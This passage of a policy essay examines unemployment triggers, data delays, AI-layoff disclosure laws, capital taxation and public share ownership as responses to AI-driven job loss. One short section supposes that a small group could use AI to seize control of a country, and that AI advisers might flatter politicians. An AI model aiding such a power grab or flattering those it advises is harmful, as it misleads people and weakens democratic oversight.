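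The simulation covers two ordinary recessions, in which unemployment rose quickly and then recovered. A slow loss of jobs might never trigger the Sahm rule. If unemployment starts at 4% and rises by 0.04 percentage points a month, it reaches 8.8% after ten years. But it is never more than 0.48 points above its low of the previous year, so the rule never starts benefits. A fixed threshold of 6.5% would start them, but only after more than five years.

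### Paying the claims

Even a well-designed trigger does little if the agency behind it can't deliver the payments. During the pandemic, many states' old computer systems couldn't handle the number of unemployment claims. As Anthropic notes, states took months to put emergency extensions into effect and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

Results also varied widely between states. Congress opened unemployment benefits to the self-employed and gig workers in 2020, and the share of unemployed people who received benefits rose as high as 88% nationally. The share was 90% in California but 25% in Florida, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. Florida's share seems to have been low mainly because its benefit period was short. More than a fifth of its claimants used up their benefits during 2020,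 compared with 6% nationally.

Those wider rules have since expired. Most self-employed people and most graduates looking for a first job can't claim. In 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that almost 75% of people who might qualify never apply.

Low take-up also distorts the insured unemployment rate, which is used in one version of the Extended Benefits trigger and counts only people claiming benefits. If AI first reduces entry-level hiring, the people affected may lack the work history needed to claim benefits, so they won't appear in that rate. Something similar may be happening now. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* reports that new claims for benefits recently fell to their lowest in more than 57 years, while young Americans have been "virtually locked out" of the job market.

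### How unemployment can miss ten million lost jobs

The ordinary unemployment rate counts people who can't claim benefits, as long as they are looking for work. If they stop looking, it can miss even a very large loss of jobs. In November 2026, the US labor force was 170.5 million people, of whom 6.9 million were unemployed, a rate of 4.0%. If AI eliminated ten million jobs and everyone who lost one stopped looking for work, the rate would rise only to 4.3%.

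| What the ten million people do | Unemployment | Participation | Share of adults with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the job losses | 4.0% | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| All look for work | 9.9% | 61.8% | 55.7% |
| Half stop looking | 7.2% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| All stop looking | 4.3% | 58.2% | 55.7% |
| All find worse jobs | 4.0% | 61.8% | 59.3% |

Anthropic's second tier would start, or nearly start, only in the first of these cases. The share of adults with a job is a better indicator, because it falls by the same amount whether or not people keep looking for work. But it also falls when a population ages. Statisticians can allow for that by counting only people aged 25 to 54, though they would then miss new graduates and people pushed into early retirement.

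None of the three measures shows when people move into worse work. Between September and November 2025, the number of Americans who worked part time because they couldn't get full-time hours rose by 909,000, according to Hunt Scanlon's *Unemployment Rises to Four-Year High*. The unemployment rate changed little. A trigger would need data on hours and pay to detect such moves.

A shrinking labor force isn't proof of hidden unemployment either. IBTimes UK reports that the number of Americans outside the labor force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November 2026, to 5.5 million. That number would probably have risen if many frustrated job-seekers were giving up.

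Participation figures come from a survey, so small changes may be noise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025), the labor force has to change by about 1.08 million over twelve months for the change to be statistically significant. It fell by about 1.04 million in the year to November 2026, just short of that threshold. The threshold equals about 0.4 percentage points of participation, so a trigger based on annual changes couldn't distinguish a "messy middle" decline of 0.3 points a year from sampling error.

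### Was it AI?

Several of these proposals would work better if the government knew which jobs AI had eliminated. Bores's second and third triggers depend on this knowledge, since somebody has to decide which industries are "affected" and how much productivity growth is "AI-driven".

Employers' own explanations are the most readily available evidence. They cited AI for 142,393 job cuts announced in 2026 through November, or 21% of the total, according to a tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). A year earlier the figure was 54,694. The increase could mean that AI is replacing more people, or that executives are blaming AI because it makes them look better than admitting to weak sales. Even if AI caused all of these cuts, they would equal fewer than one in a thousand American workers.

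From January 2027, California will require more detail. An employer that gives notice of a mass layoff caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation will have to list the jobs, tasks and type of technology involved, and the state will publish a quarterly summary. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) explains that the notice rules cover layoffs of 50 or more people at sites that have employed at least 75. A company that lets 60 people retire and gives their work to AI wouldn't have to report anything, because it laid no one off.

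A New York bill would cover that case by having employers estimate how many positions they left unfilled because of AI. The legislature passed it in June 2026, and it was awaiting the governor's signature in late July. But companies would report by March 1 each year on the previous year, so they wouldn't have to report a job lost to AI in January 2027 until March 2028. An earlier draft would also have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, dropped the tax because she had no clear answer about where the money should go, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026).

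Companies would report AI layoffs less honestly if money depended on their reports. A company that would be taxed for admitting to AI layoffs will blame something else. If blaming AI gets its former staff better benefits, it has a reason to do so. Anthropic's trigger avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on causes, so a collapse in the housing market could also set it off. That would be fine for unemployment benefits, but it would make much less sense for a tax on AI or limits on how quickly companies can use it.

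### Late, missing and revised figures

Averaging and publication both take time. If unemployment rises from 4% by half a point a month, it reaches 6.5% in the fifth month. The three-month average reaches that level in the sixth month, and officials publish it in the seventh, when actual unemployment is already 7.5%. This delay is tolerable in a recession, but it adds to the time a state needs to start paying.

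Sometimes the figure a trigger depends on is never published. The US government shut down for 44 days in October and November 2025, and a year later the jobs tables of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) still show a dash for the October 2025 participation rate. Anyone applying a rule based on three-month averages that winter would have had to improvise. A dispute in Congress can so disable a trigger without anyone voting to repeal it.

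Revisions create a different problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) first put unemployment for November 2025 at 4.6%, but the figure has since been revised to 4.5%. If a law had started payments at 4.6%, people might have had to return the money. Legislators can avoid that by writing that the first published figure counts, but the government would then sometimes act on a figure that later turns out to be wrong.

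### Would the threshold still mean the same thing?

A sensible threshold can become obsolete within two years, even without transformative AI. In 2024, the US economy needed more than 150,000 new jobs a month to keep up with its working-age population. Retirements and the crackdown on immigration have since lowered that number to between zero and 40,000, according to The Straits Times. Suppose Congress had decided in 2024 to extend unemployment benefits whenever job growth averaged less than 100,000 a month over a year. Growth has averaged about 70,000 a month in 2026, so benefits would now be extended even though unemployment is at 4%.

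Extended Benefits has a flaw that would matter more if jobs disappeared for good. To qualify, a state's unemployment rate normally has to reach 6.5% and be at least 10% higher than in the same months of one of the previous two years. If a state's unemployment rose to 12% and stayed there, the state would stop qualifying after about two years. Congress had to loosen this rule temporarily in 2010.

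A policy can also change the indicator that triggers it. The economists in the Karger survey expected a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult to lower participation by about two percentage points. Suppose such a payment starts when participation falls below 60% and ends when it recovers. If participation dropped to 59.5%, the payment would push it down to about 57.5%. The job market would then have to improve by more than two and a half points before the payment stopped. A job guarantee with the same threshold would raise participation above 60% and end, and participation would fall again. Legislators could reduce this problem by leaving people in guaranteed jobs out of the count, or by using an indicator that the policy hardly affects.

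### Would Congress honor it?

Congress can repeal any trigger it writes. In 1997 it passed a formula that automatically cut Medicare's fees to doctors when spending grew too fast. It let one cut take effect, in 2002, then passed 17 laws to block or postpone the later ones, and abolished the formula in 2015. By contrast, the automatic increases in Social Security pensions that began in 1975 have survived for half a century. Politicians seem much more willing to let a formula raise voters' benefits than cut an organized group's income.

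The AI Dividend would do both. Many people would receive the payments, but a few very rich companies would pay much of the tax and would know from the published statistics that it was coming. They already spend heavily on elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that a political committee funded mostly by AI investors and executives spent over $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost. A rival group that favors more oversight of AI raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

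A trigger still means that opponents of a new benefit need both houses of Congress and the president to stop it, instead of supporters needing them to pass it in the middle of a crisis. This advantage is largest if the original law also provides the money, because a payment that needs a new appropriation can fail if Congress does nothing. Warrants would be even harder to take back, because the government would already own them and legislators would be embarrassed to vote to sell them cheaply to the companies.

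## Which decisions can wait, and which would come too late?

A trigger lets legislators postpone the start of a policy, but they still have to choose the policy now. They could postpone the choice too, as Anthropic does for its highest tier of unemployment. It names a basic income and other candidates for that tier but isn't ready to recommend any. Waiting is sensible for some decisions, but for others a government that waits may lose the power to decide.

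### The case for waiting

Officials who wait will know more. A committee in 1925, for example, could hardly have written useful rules for the internet. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could fit a century of technical progress into a decade. They ask readers to imagine that all the inventions and ideas of 1925 to 2025 had arrived by 1935, and they admit that even someone who tried hard in 1925 couldn't have foreseen many of the problems.

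A later government may also be much richer, which would make a basic income easier to afford. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that if AI does all the work and people still control the AI, a very small tax would keep everyone comfortable.

Better advice may also be available later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers that predict the effects of laws, and AI negotiators that can examine both sides' secrets, produce a deal and then delete everything else. Anthropic expects that a society in which most income no longer comes from work will need help from AI systems. The evidence so far is mixed. Language models have predicted the results of economics experiments well but have done less well at Epoch AI's ordinary research work.

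Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts that anyone needs to settle who owns the robots before AI takes off, especially while companies need so much capital to build it. He questions whether ownership would matter if robots could supply everything people want, and he expects ideas about property to change along the way. His argument is strongest against a heavy tax on capital today, which would discourage investment immediately for a benefit that may never be needed.

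### When help would arrive too late

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. If AI will soon find new drugs far faster than people can, expanding human-led drug research now won't achieve much. They also see little value in preparing for nanotechnology yet, beyond having a few experts on it. But they think waiting is a mistake if a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or a company. A more capable AI couldn't restore the balance of power later if that group owned it.

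Some choices also take years to carry out, even when the advice is good. Politicians serve fixed terms, countries negotiate treaties slowly, and officials need time to learn an unfamiliar subject. If technology moved ten times as fast, fifty years of change at today's pace would happen during a five-year delay like the one in repairing Social Security's pension formula.

An agreement to share power or wealth may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of developing superintelligence first and China has a 20% chance, and the winner will control everything. They could agree now that the winner will keep only 80% or 20% respectively and leave the rest to the other. If the value of control rises with the square root of a country's share, the deal looks like this:

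| | Value of gambling on the whole | Value of a guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| United States (80%) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| China (20%) | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Both gain by signing today. Once one has won, it has no reason to sign, because keeping everything is worth 1 to it. The same reasoning applies to shareholders in rival AI companies, who don't yet know which company will succeed. The deal would be hard to enforce, because the winner would also be best placed to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that making such promises credible is very challenging.

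Leaving decisions to AI also raises the question of whose AI it will be. An AI adviser might help a politician pursue his own interests or refuse to, and it might flatter him or challenge his views. Perhaps only the heads of a few companies will have access to the best advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials already choose human advisers partly for their loyalty. They want governments to decide early who gets access to AI advisers and what those advisers should refuse to do.

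They also suggest that an AI could earn trust by making forecasts that people can check. That would work for next quarter's unemployment rate, but nobody can wait forty years to see whether an AI's pension system is sound before adopting it.

To recognize when time is running out, they propose agreeing in advance on what will count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads is a similar measure.

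Most of their examples concern weapons, seizures of power and outer space. A planner needs a separate reason to think that delaying decisions on taxes and benefits is dangerous.

### Could the owners become impossible to tax?

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the hammers, adding capital no longer lowers returns in this way, and people without capital can no longer catch up by earning a wage.

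Share ownership would be very unequal from the start. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. If dividends rose by $1 trillion a year, the poorest half would receive about $60 more each. Much of their wealth is in modest homes, which contribute nothing to making robots. The companies likely to gain most may not be open to ordinary investors. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

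Inequality alone doesn't show that a government has to act early, because it could tax the owners later. The argument for acting early is that the owners may be able to block the tax by then. Many historians and economists think democracy spread partly because industry needed large numbers of workers who could organize and strike. People may lose that influence if nobody needs their work. Dynan and colleagues quote this argument as Trammell and Patel's own view, but in their essay Trammell and Patel attribute it to other writers and disagree with it.

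Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also suggest that ordinary people could keep some power through their ability to cause harm, for example with engineered viruses. Jan Kulveit, whose reply Mowshowitz endorses, expects people to lose their capacity for useful violence along with their share of capital. Kulveit's view seems more likely, since a virus that kills people would do little damage to a state run by machines.

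The history of the US income tax gives reasons both to wait and to act early. The top rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% five years later, so a government can tax concentrated wealth heavily after it has built up. But the increase paid for a war that needed millions of soldiers and factory workers, and full automation would remove that need. AI investors have already spent money to keep Alex Bores out of Congress, and owners might resist a tax in the same way.

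Even a government willing to tax capital might find that it had gone elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. At 100% a year, this takes a year at most. Trammell and Patel think governments would therefore have to tax capital together. They add that a low-tax country might soon grow larger than the rest of the world combined, and nobody could then force it to join. An international agreement is already hard to reach and might be impossible by then.

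### Would an early capital tax help?

The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that a labor share of zero is an extreme case. For wages to fall to almost no share of income, new machines must keep earning enough to attract investors, however many machines already exist. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want a 3% return, new machines must always produce 33 cents a year for each dollar invested. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, perhaps to 70%, and then stop.

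That is a good objection to the forecast, but a capital share of 70% would still be far above today's 47%. Owners could have great political influence without receiving all of a country's income.

His objection to taxing capital is more serious. Suppose savers won't invest for less than 5% a year after tax. With a 50% tax on capital income, an investment has to earn 10% before tax, so companies stop building machines that would have earned 7%. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. A capital tax introduced while most people still live on wages could therefore hurt many of the people it is meant to help, even if the revenue helps those without jobs. This assumes that savers would rather spend their money than accept less than 5%, which may not be true of people who are too rich to spend much of it.

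Basil Halperin said on Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, in the episode *Basil Halperin*, that governments should tax consumption, pollution and unimproved land instead of capital. A capital tax penalizes someone who saves a dollar to spend later, while a consumption tax treats spending now and later alike. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which limits what a government can raise by taxing them. Halperin agrees that nobody knows how fast that share will rise.

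A consumption tax suits a government that wants to wait. Dynan and colleagues point out that it can still reach extraordinary profits after investors have made them, as long as the investors haven't spent most of the money. But in January 2026 Trammell and Patel added to their essay that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would not stop ownership from concentrating. A government that mainly wants revenue can therefore wait longer than one that is worried about concentrated power.

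Mowshowitz thinks the exchange assumes too much because, like Kulveit, he doubts that people would keep most of the capital or that today's property rights would last. If they are right, neither buying shares early nor introducing a tax later would help much. Early ownership matters most if AI greatly reduces the value of work while courts, elections and stock markets continue to function.

### What $1,000 can do

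Two proposals are supposed to need an early start because investments take time to grow. One would give each person an account that holds shares, and the other would create a public wealth fund that owns shares on everyone's behalf.

The federal government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic wants to make such accounts permanent and extend them, first to young adults and to workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Some of the money could be paid in shares of AI companies. People could also withdraw money for retraining or moving house. This would help them through a job change but leave less in the account if jobs disappeared for good.

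The table shows how $1,000 grows at 5% a year after inflation.

| Years invested | Value | Income a year at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,280 | $64 |
| 10 | $1,630 | $81 |
| 30 | $4,320 | $216 |

If upheaval comes in five years, starting now adds $280 to each account. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts can't make up for permanent job loss that comes soon, and Imas told Patel that the accounts wouldn't help with a shock six months away.

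Thirty years of growth isn't enough either if the first deposit is small. Someone who wants $15,000 a year from a 5% return needs $300,000, which requires a deposit of about $69,000 thirty years earlier. Deposits for 340 million Americans would total about $24 trillion, roughly three-quarters of a year's GDP. With any amount Congress might plausibly spend, the accounts would supplement wages or benefits but couldn't replace them.

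### What if AI shares soar?

Transformative AI could make some companies enormously profitable, so ordinary returns may be the wrong assumption. The next table uses invented numbers to show what $1,000 might be worth after five years. The broad fund starts with 10% of its money in AI developers.

| What happens | Broad fund | AI developers only |
|---|---|---|
| All shares return 5% a year | $1,280 | $1,280 |
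| AI developers' shares rise twentyfold, others return 5% a year | $3,150 | $20,000 |
| AI developers fail, other companies' shares double | $1,800 | $0 |

The case in the last row is quite possible. Trammell and Patel note that companies that develop a new technology have usually received only a small part of the gains. Railways, for example, did less for the people who built and owned them than for those who could now send goods more cheaply. When Imas raised the problem of choosing which shares to buy, Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic's value went to zero and some unknown robotics company took over. A broad fund avoids betting on one company but still misses start-ups open only to private investors.

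Insurance is a better reason for a government to buy shares early than the hope of a bargain. If AI moves income from workers to owners, shares should pay more just as wages pay less. The shares won't necessarily be a bargain, because investors who expect large profits have already bid up the price. Share prices could also fall while dividends rose, because fast growth raises interest rates, which makes distant profits less valuable today. A laid-off worker who had to sell her shares might then not do well, even though a fund that relies on dividends would.

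Ownership also offers some political protection. Imas worries that people who depend on a government check would be vulnerable to whoever is in power, whereas a shareholder has a property right. According to Dynan and colleagues, a narrow majority in Congress can change a tax rate, but it would be harder, politically and legally, to give up a public stake in companies. Companies also work hard to reduce their taxes, but they want to pay their owners more.

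People with individual accounts can sell their shares and spend the money, and in an economy without wages they could never rebuild their savings. Trammell and Patel therefore consider limits on how fast people could spend. Individuals can't sell their share of a public fund, but politicians can spend the fund's money or use its shareholder votes to reward allies. Norway's fund has avoided the worst of this for three decades, but under a government that still depends on its voters.

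How a government pays for the shares also matters. Trammell would raise the money with a broad tax and buy shares at the market price. He hopes politicians won't seize part of a well-known company instead.

Poorer countries may have more reason than the United States to buy foreign shares early. Many of them have grown by importing machines for their workers to use. Trammell and Patel expect that if machines no longer need workers, incomes in different countries will stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. But the countries that most need foreign shares have the least money to buy them.

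### A test for three proposals

For each proposal, a government can ask whether waiting would close off an option and how hard the step would be to undo. It makes sense to act early when delay would close off an option and the step is easy to undo, and to wait when the step is hard to undo and useful evidence is coming.

A small public fund that buys shares in thousands of companies passes the test for early action. Depositing $1,000 per person would cost about $340 billion, or roughly 1% of GDP. Setting up the fund's rules, staff and accounts takes years, and a government that starts during an upheaval may finish too late. If AI changes the economy less than expected, the government can sell the shares and lose only the fund's running costs and any fall in the shares' value.

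A permanent basic income should wait, because a government would find it very hard to withdraw once people had arranged their lives around it. Voters could still create one later if they kept the power to tax. Waiting would also give governments time to learn from employment figures whether displaced people are finding new work. They could also track whether capital is starting to reproduce itself without workers, and Trammell and Forethought, a research group, have discussed how to measure this. In the meantime, a government can build the payment system. A heavy tax on capital should also wait, since it could lower wages while most people still depend on them.

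The test doesn't settle whether the public should take a large stake, say 20%, in the leading AI companies. Waiting could rule this out, because shareholders may be more willing to share future profits before they know which company will win, and they may be much more powerful later. But the obstacles that would stop a later Congress from giving the stake away would also make a mistake hard to correct. The government might choose the wrong companies, or hesitate to regulate businesses whose dividends it needed.

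Officials would then have to estimate probabilities after all. If an unnecessary stake costs 10 units and failing to buy a necessary one costs 50, buying is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is above one in six. Informed people could easily disagree about whether the chance is that high. Warrants would be easier to justify, because the government could let them expire if the shares never soared. But a warrant carries no vote until the government uses it to buy shares, so it does little to address the worry that a few owners will control the companies.
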